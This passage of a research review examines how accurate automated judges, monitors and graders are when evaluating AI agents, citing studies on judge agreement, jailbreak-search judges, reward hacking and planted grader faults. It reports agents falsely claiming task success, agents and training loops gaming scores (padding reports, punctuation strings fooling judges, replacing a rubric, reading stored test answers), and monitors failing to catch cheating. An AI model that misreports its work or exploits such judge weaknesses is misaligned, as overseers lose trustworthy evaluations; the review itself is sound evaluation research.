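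Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, provide a good example. Six models each solved 30 school mathematics problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value. A detector recorded that the agent had checked a result whenever it repeated an earlier calculation. One of the researchers reviewed 81 runs for genuine checks, with these results:

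| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: did not check | 2 | 63 |

The detector and the reviewer agree on 67 of the 81 runs, or 82.7%. The expected agreement is (16 × 6 + 65 × 75)/81², or 75.8%, so κ is (0.827 − 0.758)/(1 − 0.758) = 0.29. A detector that always output "did not check" would agree with the reviewer on 75 runs, or 92.6%, and have a κ of zero. Only 4 of the 16 checks the detector recorded were real. For example, it recorded checks for models that were stuck in a loop repeating the same calculation.

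The other detectors in the study agreed with the reviewer every time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the reviewer could see the automatic labels. For 67 of the 90 runs reviewed, the reviewer accepted all the labels in one step. Those 67 confirmations are the only evidence for the detector that marks final answers right or wrong.

κ can be far below raw agreement for judges of single answers too. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges and found that κ was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

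Cohen's κ depends on how common failures are. Suppose an oracle has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If half the runs are failures, it agrees with people 92.5% of the time and κ is 0.85. If 2% are failures, the same oracle's agreement rises to 94.9%, but κ falls to 0.40 and precision falls from 95% to 27%. A κ from a balanced sample is therefore of little use for judging an oracle in a search where failures are rare, unless the paper also reports sensitivity and specificity.

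Agreement between judges is even weaker evidence, because judges can share a mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that marked an agent as hallucinating when the agent had only reported a teammate's false statement. Three new judges agreed with one another about equally well on whether the agent had mentioned a false statement (κ = 0.78) and whether it had asserted one (κ = 0.76). Their majority answer to the first question largely matched the original judge's flags (κ = 0.71). On the second question, which is the one that matters for hallucination, each new judge agreed with the original much less (κ between 0.36 and 0.41). The agreement among the new judges could not have revealed that the original judge was detecting mentions rather than assertions.

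### False claims of success

Some judges give a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and a tester can choose how high a score counts as a failure. The *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate failed runs from sound ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound run, counting ties as half. Suppose a judge gives two failed runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound runs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs of a failed and a sound run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A judge that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5. Unlike κ, the AUROC does not depend on the share of runs that failed.

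*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies agents that claim success when the database shows otherwise. The task checker marked 1,730 of 9,876 published τ²-bench runs, by eight families of models, as failures. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the agent's last message. In 616 the agent claimed to have done something it had not done ("false success"), in 753 it admitted that it could not finish ("honest failure"), and the rest were unclear. People checked a sample of 200 labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently.

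Five judges, all models from 2024 or 2025, then tried to tell false successes from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the best AUROC, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's last message. Giving it the full task specification did not help (0.63). Judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. They usually rated failure as more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely claimed success.

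A simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words did much better, with an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks it had not seen, but it was trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, while the judges had no training examples. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, it rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. The classifier is therefore better suited to monitoring a service that already has labelled runs than to a search in a new environment.

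Two of Advani's other comparisons seem to overstate the judges' weakness. Reviewing the 10% of runs that a classifier of this type scores highest reportedly catches 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the reported precisions imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs and about 45% of the judge's. A tenth of the judge's runs could contain at most about 22% of its false successes, so even a perfect judge would have caught far less than 72%.

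The other comparison comes from AppWorld, where the best judge separated false successes from honest failures with an AUROC of only 0.54, while a classifier reached 0.95. However, the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" for every run in both groups. A judge that gave this answer with equal confidence each time would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the low score is weak evidence of how well judges can detect failure.

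### Rules and judges on web tasks

Neither judges nor programs consistently raise fewer false alarms. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. Experts labelled each run, and the researchers compared the verdicts of 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rules with those labels. They treat success as the positive class, so their "precision" is the share of passed runs that experts labelled successful. Their "recall" is the share of successful runs that were passed, which is specificity when failure is the positive class.

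The rules had a precision of 83.8%, while no judge exceeded 70%. Lù and colleagues therefore warn against using judges to select successful runs for training. But the rules identified only 55.9% of the successes, compared with 83.1% for the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o. One rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because the rule accepted only the park's name.

For a failure search, the ranking reverses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs are successes, which is roughly in line with the experts' labels. The published rates then imply the following:

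| Oracle | Real failures marked, of 700 | Sound runs marked, of 300 | Precision of the failure list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 668 | 132 | 83% |
| GPT-4o judge | 592 | 51 | 92% |

The judge misses more failures, but a smaller share of the failures it reports are false alarms. It typically misses a failure by crediting the agent with something the agent didn't do. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge accepted the claim.

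In the same study, experts also recorded whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects. A judge can be much worse at answering this question. When a GPT-4o mini judge flagged a run for side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time.

*Back to Basics* (2026) also found a judge somewhat more accurate than programmed checks on web tasks. In a human audit of 120 runs, weighted to represent 3,759, a judge that read screenshots was right 92.2% of the time and the programs 88.9%. But both were about 98% accurate on 549 cases from human demonstrations, so an oracle can look better on tidy examples than on the runs agents produce. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A rule requiring agents to call tools in a particular order caught all 50 planted errors of one type with no false alarms on clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that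 the task checker passed.

### Studies with high agreement

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the best agreement with human labels. It tests whether agents carry out dangerous instructions on a real computer, such as stopping a security service. For each case, the test writers specify in advance what compliance and refusal look like in the agent's reply and on the machine. One GPT-4o judge reads the reply, and another compares the output of inspection commands, such as the status of the firewall, with the expected patterns.

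Six students labelled 351 cases, with two students labelling each case, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The judge of the replies was wrong in 4.0% of cases (κ = 0.918), and the judge of the machine's state was wrong in 2.0% (κ = 0.960). GPT-4o was also one of Advani's judges and never exceeded an AUROC of 0.55 there, so the choice of model does not explain this success. Because the students followed the same rules as the judges, the result shows that GPT-4o can apply the patterns much as people do, but not whether the patterns are right.

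Even this accuracy might not be enough for a failure search. If the judge that checks the machine's state were wrong equally often on failed and successful runs, its sensitivity and specificity would both be 98%. If 2% of runs failed, half of the runs it flagged as failures would actually be successes.

Judges also agree closely with people on narrow questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) compared a GPT-5.5 judge with human judgments on 941 decisions about whether a run met a particular requirement, and found 96% agreement (κ about 0.90). Two runs of the judge differed from each other on 3.3% of decisions and from the human judgments on 3.6% and 3.4%, so the judge disagreed with people about as often as it disagreed with itself. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a judge of agents' written replies matched people on 92 of the 96 replies where two raters agreed. In the other four cases, the judge failed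 replies that the raters had passed.

Overall agreement hides a difference that matters in a search, because people often confirm a judge's passes more readily than its failures.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Failures that people confirmed | Passes that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShellBench* (2026) | Single true-or-false criteria | 64 of 80 (80%) | 186 of 198 (94%) |
| *VADE* (2026) | Scored items in finance and law answers | 38 of 46 (83%) | 573 of 586 (98%) |
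| *VADE* | Whole answers | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Whether evidence supports the agent's statements | 30 or 32 of 60, depending on the reviewer | 60 of 60 |

The column of confirmed failures shows precision, the share of marked failures that a tester reading the list would find to be real. Precision was even lower for *ShellBench*'s safety criteria, at 10 of 17. *One Success Isn't Reliability* used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 as judges, so strong models alone do not solve the problem. These judges fail too many runs, whereas Im's small judge passed nearly everything.

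In *VADE*, the judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of single items but only 81.7% of whole answers, because an answer passes only if every item does. High agreement on single criteria therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement on whole runs, which *ShellBench* did not measure.

### Monitors that look for cheating

An oracle can also correctly determine whether a run failed but get the cause wrong. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests models that monitor an agent for cheating. The agent must match delivery records to orders, and it sees a score equal to the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the report or by marking them complete without evidence. Honest failures count as negatives because the monitor should flag only cheating. The labels come from a program that replays each run, not from people.

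In the first study, 14 runs contained attempts to cheat, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes. With one prompt, a small Llama model flagged 13 of the 14 attempts, but also 20 of the honest failures and 4 of the successes, so about a third of its flags were right. With a second prompt, it raised no false alarms but caught only four attempts. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the second prompt, caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. Its AUROC was 0.80, with a wide 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93. A check with two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts and flagged one honest failure, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the rules restate the definition of the labels.

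A larger study suggests that the small model mostly flags ordinary work, rather than mistaking failure for cheating. With the first prompt, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. A calibration set with few successes would have hidden the high rate of flags on honest successes.

Kezendirane then scripted 25 runs with a form of cheating that neither the prompts nor the rules covered. The agent raised its score by adding irrelevant orders to the report and completing them. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but never flagged it, even with a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The two rules caught none of these runs. The small model flagged all 25, so it would rank best of the three on verdicts alone, but its explanations all described the agent removing required orders, which had not happened.

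### Why the results differ so much

The results differ partly because the judges have different things to compare the run with. In *LITMUS*, the judge compares a command's output with a pattern written for that case. Im's judge had to infer the correct outcome from a conversation, and Advani's judges often had to notice that something had not happened. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that on hard tool-calling tasks without a reference answer, judges of all sizes levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy.

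More evidence does not reliably help, though. The policy document made little difference to Im's small judge and made the strong one far too strict. Giving Kezendirane's small monitor a list of every change to the report and the orders raised its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20 of 35. In *AgentJudgeBench*, even a reference answer sometimes reduced agreement, while structured rubrics raised it by up to 6.5 points. Giving the judge a specific question seems to matter more than giving it all the evidence.

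A judge may be asked about an agent's text or about the state of the system it acted on. It can assess whether a reply is clear and complete by reading it. The judge and the raters in *CRM-Agent-Bench* agreed closely on such questions, but neither saw the database, so their agreement doesn't show whether the agent changed the right record. Questions about a whole run are harder even when the log contains the answer. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on concrete questions about coding agents, such as which files they read. Agreement was weaker on whether the agents followed their instructions, since the judge had to trace the effect of many actions across a long log.

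Finally, human annotators do not always agree with each other. Im's two annotators gave the same answer about policy compliance on 65% of runs. After they met to clarify the criterion, agreement rose to 74%, but κ stayed at about 0.3 because both now answered "compliant" more often. None of the four main oracles matched the final labels on this question better than a rule that called every run compliant. For Adeniji and colleagues, two annotators labelled runs without seeing the automatic labels. Their κ with each other on whether the agent had checked a result was only 0.29, about the same as the κ between the detector and the original reviewer. On questions like these, low agreement between an oracle and human labels may reflect an unclear definition as much as a bad oracle, so a tester would need to clarify the definition before estimating any error rate.

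Disagreement between human reviewers does not always explain why their labels differ from the judges' verdicts. The two reviewers in *One Success Isn't Reliability* agreed with each other on 95% of cases (κ = 0.87) but rejected about half of the failures that the judges had reported.

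## Experiments with searches steered by a judge

The error rates in the previous section come from runs that were not selected by a search. Other studies examine searches and training processes that use a judge's verdicts to decide what to keep. Nearly all of them concern single answers from a language model rather than runs of an agent with tools, but together they cover both kinds of oracle error. A search for harmful answers tends to collect false failures, which are harmless answers that the judge marks as harmful. When a model is trained to get a judge's approval, it tends to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which are missed failures.

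### Harmful outputs that were mostly harmless

The largest set of human labels comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 study of automated attacks, which look for prompts that make a model comply with a harmful request. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. One attack, best-of-N, made up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the wording. Others revised the prompt step by step, and one of these used a judge's score to choose the next change.

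The StrongREJECT judge scored every output from 0 to 1, and people labelled 6,642 outputs that scored above 0.5. They used a fairly loose standard, counting an output as harmful if the model had at least partly complied, even if what it wrote was inaccurate or unusable. Even so, only 1,437 of the outputs (22%) were harmful. (The paper mistakenly gives 22% as the harmless share.) If a failure means a harmful output, nearly four in five of these outputs were false positives. The figure pools all the attacks and models, so a different mix would give a different precision.

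Sampling many outputs (best-of-N) inflated the reported success most. An attack usually counts as successful if the judge marks any output for a request, so an attack with thousands of attempts has thousands of chances of a false mark. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on its outputs, best-of-N fell from the highest rate to the lowest in one comparison. This correction suits a search that stops at the first output the judge marks. If the judge has marked many outputs for the same request, it is more likely that at least one is a real success.

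The researchers therefore recommend collecting several marks per request. If each mark had an independent 22% chance of being real, at least one of five would be real 70% of the time, and at least one of ten 91% of the time. The labelled outputs show the same tendency, with best-of-N needing more marks than the other attacks. But if the judge makes a persistent error on a request, all the extra marks may be false too. Collecting several marks also doesn't identify which one is real, so someone still has to read them. The researchers calculated the benefit from outputs they had already labelled and did not test the rule in new searches.

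People rated marked outputs from late in an attack about as harmful as those from early on, and the judges' accuracy showed no steady trend as attacks continued. The researchers suggest that attacks mainly overcome a model's refusal and have little effect on how harmful its answer then is. Since people labelled only marked outputs, their labels don't show whether the attacks found more of them as they went on.

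### Were the judges really no better than a coin flip?

The researchers tested four other judges, the ones the study's title refers to, on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of which were harmful. Three of the judges classified 51% to 59% of these outputs correctly. A different threshold would not have helped much. A judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's outputs, depending on the attack.

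These figures do not give the judges' accuracy on all outputs, because the sample contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had already marked. Few of these were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful, and two judges both mark those 200 and the same 490 harmless ones. Each judge is right about 95% of the outputs. But if we take a sample of the outputs that the first judge marked, and half of the sample is harmful, the second judge marks all of it and is right 50% of the time.

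A judge can therefore be highly accurate overall and still score near chance in such a sample, provided that the judges share their mistakes. If the second judge had made its 490 false marks independently of the first, it would still have passed about 95% of the harmless outputs in the sample. When the researchers tested each judge on the outputs that the other three all got wrong, three of the four judges were right on only 17% to 30% of them, which is direct evidence of shared mistakes. Agreement among the judges did not imply that they were correct, because for some requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

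In a search, a second judge's accuracy matters on the outputs that the first judge has marked, because the search reports only those and a tester will apply the second judge to them. This list leaves out the easy refusals that would raise the second judge's accuracy. If the second judge marks half of the harmful outputs on the list and half of the harmless ones, the list becomes half as long, but its precision stays at 22%.

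The researchers also kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain is automatic, because they chose the requests using the judges' accuracy on the same data. A failure search that dropped its hardest tasks would also miss any real failures on them.

### A search that fooled its own evaluator

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for varied prompts that make a model respond unsafely. The search keeps a grid in which each cell combines a category of harm with a style of prompt and holds the best prompt found so far. It takes a prompt from one cell, has a language model rewrite it for a second cell, and gives the rewritten prompt to the target model. If the response is more harmful than the one from the second cell's current prompt, the rewritten prompt replaces the current one.

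Samvelyan's account of how an early version went wrong appears in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such stories by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). That version used a classifier's probability that a response was unsafe as the score to maximise. The rewritten prompts became so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target model, and the classifier began to mark safe responses as unsafe. The search favoured these prompts, so the grid filled with ones that did not work. The team then switched to a judge that compares two responses, which Samvelyan says "proved more resilient".

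The 2024 paper tested this change by comparing two versions of the search. The first replaced a prompt when Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the response to a new prompt a higher probability of being unsafe. The second asked Llama 2 70B which of the two responses was more harmful. The first version had the higher success rate when Llama Guard judged the responses, but the lower rate when GPT-4 judged them. It also stalled, because once a prompt had the maximum score of 1.0, no other prompt could beat it.

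The experiment is good evidence that the search had exploited Llama Guard, but weaker evidence that comparisons are better than scores. The two versions used different models as well as different formats, so scores from Llama 2 70B might have worked as well as its comparisons did. Also, GPT-4 rather than people judged whether the attacks succeeded. GPT-4 agreed with human labels on 81% of a sample of 100 responses, about as often as people agreed with each other, but Samvelyan and colleagues do not report human labels separately for the score-based search.

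Other evidence on comparisons is mixed. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and the best response tied with at least one other 99% of the time. Asking the judge to compare responses directly broke most ties and improved its choices between two responses. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found comparisons easier to manipulate than absolute scores. Adding features that a judge favors but that don't improve the answer flipped about 35% of comparisons and only 9% of absolute scores. A search that keeps altering its prompts could easily find such features.

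A comparison also can't show that a failure occurred. If both responses are harmless, one still wins and stays in the grid. A failure search could use comparisons to choose its next configuration, but it would need a separate verdict before counting a response as a failure.

Dharna and colleagues report a similar problem with ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and has a language model label the skills each requires. In one test, the generator added comments listing skills that its code did not use, and the labeller included those skills in its labels. The developers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code. The closest equivalent for an agent's run would be to judge the run without seeing the agent's account of what it did. Advani's best judge worked this way, but it was still poor at separating true claims of success from false ones.

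### A second judge outside the search

Another possible safeguard is a second judge whose verdicts the search never uses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) monitors training this way: every 20 steps, the judge that provides the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses. A constant bias in either judge doesn't change the gap between their scores, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge specifically. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The researchers treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as ground truth.

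Such a check can fail if the judges make the same errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning step by step. When the models could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 points.

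Zhou then tested the wrong answers on judges that had not been used in the training. The table shows the share of these answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, if all must accept | 44% | 55% |

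A tester who used Llama as the second judge would have noticed a problem, because Llama's rate rose by 9 points while the training judge's rose by 26. But the tester would have underestimated its size. When Zhou instead trained the model to satisfy the whole panel, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The two rates rose by about the same amount, so comparing them would have given almost no warning. Zhou could see the problem only by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones.

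Selection without any training had a similar effect. When a small judge chose the best of 16 programs for each problem instead of grading a single one, the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points. The true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's worked much better than adding judges. A judge told to recompute the answer while assessing the model's still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the model's answer throughout. The method requires an answer that can be matched exactly and a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of these problems.

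*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a small study in which an LLM judge rewarded faulty code. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.) Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four short Python tasks, and the search built on the highest-scoring ones. Half of each score came from tests available to the search, and half from a Claude Opus 4.8 judge using a standard prompt from a popular evaluation toolkit. On a task about merging intervals, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. They merged intervals that did not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks.

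When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no faulty solution scored well in either run. On a second task, parsing durations, the same change raised the number of high-scoring faulty solutions from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong. The other two tasks were too easy to test the method, since Sonnet solved them from the start.

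A larger model was not always the better judge. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. With Haiku as the judge and the ordinary prompt, only 4 of 96 solutions scored well but failed the hidden tests. Asking a judge to solve a few tasks before the search takes little effort, and in this study it predicted well where the judge would go wrong.

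A judge of an agent's run could commit first by writing down the expected final state before it reads the record. It would work like an automatically generated task checker and have the same weakness, since the expected state could be wrong.

### Which errors a training process finds

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in their judge when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short phrases that usually introduce a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted these phrases even though it had the correct answers. The researchers then tested ten fixed strings, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted a punctuation mark on up to 35% of the questions in one dataset. Two large open models accepted one of the phrases on 60% to 90% of questions.

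Asking the judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help, but retraining did. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 model answers, labelled them as wrong, and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judges rejected the test strings almost every time, although the larger one still accepted a few of them on 4% to 5% of questions in one dataset.

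Newer judges can still have this flaw. Lyu and colleagues tested two models from 2026 on similar strings. One accepted a single symbol on 85% of problems, while the other accepted each string on at most 1.5%.

How much a flaw matters in training also depends on how often the model triggers it, so the prediction method of Lyu and colleagues, described earlier, uses both rates. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether a model would exploit it. Models exploited one judge with 98% accuracy in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited another with 93% accuracy in only one of three.

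The researchers also tested whether a simple rule could close a loophole. In four runs, they added a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer, and recorded in advance which kind they expected the model to exploit. They predicted correctly in three. When the rule blocked the kind the model had exploited before, the model found another, only 10 or 20 steps later in a run of 300. When the rule blocked the kind the judge accepted most often, the model still exploited the more common kind it had exploited before.

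All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, so a single worthless answer that the judge accepts earns a high reward when the rest are wrong.

The prediction method supports the earlier suggestion to correct the oracle after a blind first round, though nobody seems to have tested this on agents. A tester could count the false failures in that round by cause. Each count would reflect both how often the search reaches an oracle error and how often the oracle then marks the run as a failure. The tester could fix the most common causes first and then repeat the check, since another error may become the most common cause.

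### Rules beside the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated loops that use a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the versions that score best, in order to improve the agent. A related loop tunes the judge, which rates code from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80% of the time on 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on all 54 directories.

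Some of that drop is probably overfitting, meaning that the judge's instructions fit the tuning examples too closely. But the two figures also use different labels. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39, so the 51.9% doesn't measure agreement with people on the full set. If the 15 tuning directories were the ones that the engineers rated, the judge agreed with the model's ratings on 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The tuning sample is also small. Agreement on 12 of 15 directories has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 93%, even before allowing for the tuning.

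The loops also exploited their scoring. One filled an agent's explanations with terms that made the judge more likely to accept them, and the share of accepted explanations rose from 23% to 80% although the agent was no better at finding defects. Another replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then not read the judge's replies, so it gave every item a default rating of 3. These defaults happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the loop kept the broken version. Similarly, a failure search that counts a crashed checker as an agent failure may learn to crash the checker.

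Wahi's remedy is a set of fixed rules that no language model can overrule. They limit the size of each change, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and check that the output still has the right format. The loop also reruns the tests after each change and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. Another safeguard is a test that an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi found this idea by accident when agents that had found the stored answers passed all 47 tests in a set, including one whose expected answer made no sense. Without access to the stored answers, the pass rate was 68%.

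Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds, but this is limited evidence that the rules help, because there was no comparison with a loop that lacked them. Two rejections occurred because the model that wrote the changes had been given different limits from those the program enforced. Another involved the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says elsewhere was caught by a person. The most convincing cases are six changes that a language model had approved but that lowered the pass rate when the tests were rerun, in one case from 89% to 33%.

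A failure search could reverse the impossible test by mixing in runs known to be sound, such as a run of the reference solution. If the oracle marks one of these as a failure, the tester should examine the oracle before trusting its other marks.

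## Experiments that plant faults in the oracle

Another way to test an oracle is to plant a fault and see whether anything detects it. Software engineers have used this method, called *mutation testing*, since the 1970s. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and run the program's tests on the changed copy, or *mutant*. The share of mutants that fail at least one test measures how good the tests are. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so testers try to exclude those mutants from the count.

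Researchers can change the oracle's code and see whether a set of checks on the oracle detects the change. In the refund example, a mutant might accept "at least one refund" instead of "exactly one". Researchers can also leave the oracle unchanged and plant mistakes in the runs it judges, for instance by adding a second refund to a correct run. Security researchers have tested their own checking tools this way. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) mentions a project that tried 20,303 mutants on nine detectors of misused cryptography.

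### Eight checks on a grader

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, planted faults in the grader of τ-bench, the shop and airline benchmark described earlier. Eight automatic checks then had to find them. Five are invariants, which must hold whatever the task:

- Grading must not change the state that the grader examines.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
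- The order in which the grader takes the runs must not affect the verdicts.
- If an error occurs during grading, the grader must restore the state and report the error.
- After the session ends, the environment must still hold the state that the agent left, with no extra actions in the record.

The other three are *known-answer controls*, runs whose correct verdict the tester knows in advance:

- A run in which the agent does nothing must fail, and so must one in which it states the required answers without making the required changes.
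- The reference solution must pass.
- A run that gives a required answer in an equivalent form must pass.

The do-nothing control catches oracles that miss failures. The other two controls catch oracles that report failures that did not happen, so they matter most for a failure search. Monperrus describes a project in which 12 of the 127 defects were in the oracles and related test tools. In one case, a script timed out on a healthy machine because it was waiting for a startup message that the machine had already printed. A known-good run would reveal this fault.

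*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) applied the equivalent-answer control on a large scale to programs that check mathematical answers. Xin rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was a false failure and nobody had to label anything. Four widely used checkers gave 307,420 verdicts. They accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the original reference answers. For one common configuration, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the false failures on answer formats it was supposed to accept.

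### What the checks caught

Chen planted seven classes of fault. For most of them, one check was indispensable, because without it some variants would have escaped.

| Planted fault | Indispensable check |
|---|---|
| The grader changes the state and never restores it | Doing nothing must fail |
| The grader restores the state only if no error occurs | Errors must leave no trace |
| The grader restores the database but not the record of actions | None, because several checks overlap |
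| The verdict depends on which runs came earlier | Order must not matter |
| The grader passes every run | Doing nothing must fail |
| The grader ignores the database | Doing nothing must fail |
| The grader accepts only one exact form of an answer | Equivalent answers must pass |

Chen wrote 21 variants of these faults and tried each on the shop grader, the airline grader and a synthetic grader written for the study. In 6 of the 63 combinations, the altered grader gave the same results as the original in the test runs. The checks caught the fault in 54 of the other 57 and flagged none of the unaltered graders.

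A simpler set of checks missed 20 of those 54. One of those checks graded a run twice and compared only the verdicts, so it could not detect a grader that returned the same verdict both times but left the wrong state behind. It caught none of the 57 faults.

On all three targets, the full set of checks missed the same variant, a grader that catches its own internal errors and continues without reporting them. The check for this fault deliberately causes an error and tests whether the grader restores the state and reports the error. Because this grader hid the error, the check found nothing to examine and recorded "not applicable". A tester could close the gap by treating "not applicable" as an alarm whenever the check should have applied. *Veritas* tries to prevent the fault earlier by forbidding the model that writes its checkers from using error handling that hides a failed judgement.

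### A grader that overwrote the agent's work

One of the planted faults reproduces a real defect in τ-bench. The grader builds the target by resetting the database and replaying the reference solution in the agent's environment, but it never restores the agent's database. This doesn't affect the first verdict, because the grader saves a fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. However, Chen's software graded each run again after the session ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that did nothing but say goodbye would have passed the database check.

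Other users of the benchmark had already reported the side effect. Chen measured how it changed the results of 4,320 shop runs by four agents. Running the agents again would have produced different runs, so Chen replayed their recorded tool calls in a clean database. All 33,402 tool results matched the original text exactly, which is good evidence that the replay reproduced what had happened. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

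The correction changed 1,244 verdicts from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The faulty grading had detected only 247 of the 1,491 failures in the corrected verdicts, a sensitivity of 17%.

The correction also affected some agents more than others.

| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
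| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third. Its original lead was too small to mean much, but the top two Qwen models are now ahead of it by more than chance would easily explain. The corrected results do not clearly separate those two models from each other. The effect varied even more between tasks. The median task lost 19 points, and nine of the 30 lost more than 40.

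When Chen put the defect back into the repaired grader, the end-of-session check raised an alarm on every task sampled. The corrected success rate may still be too high because the grader also accepts a required number inside a longer one. An agent that should say "40" would pass with "140" or "400". None of the eight checks detects this because no control gives the grader a nearly correct answer.

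### How the same kind of fault creates failures

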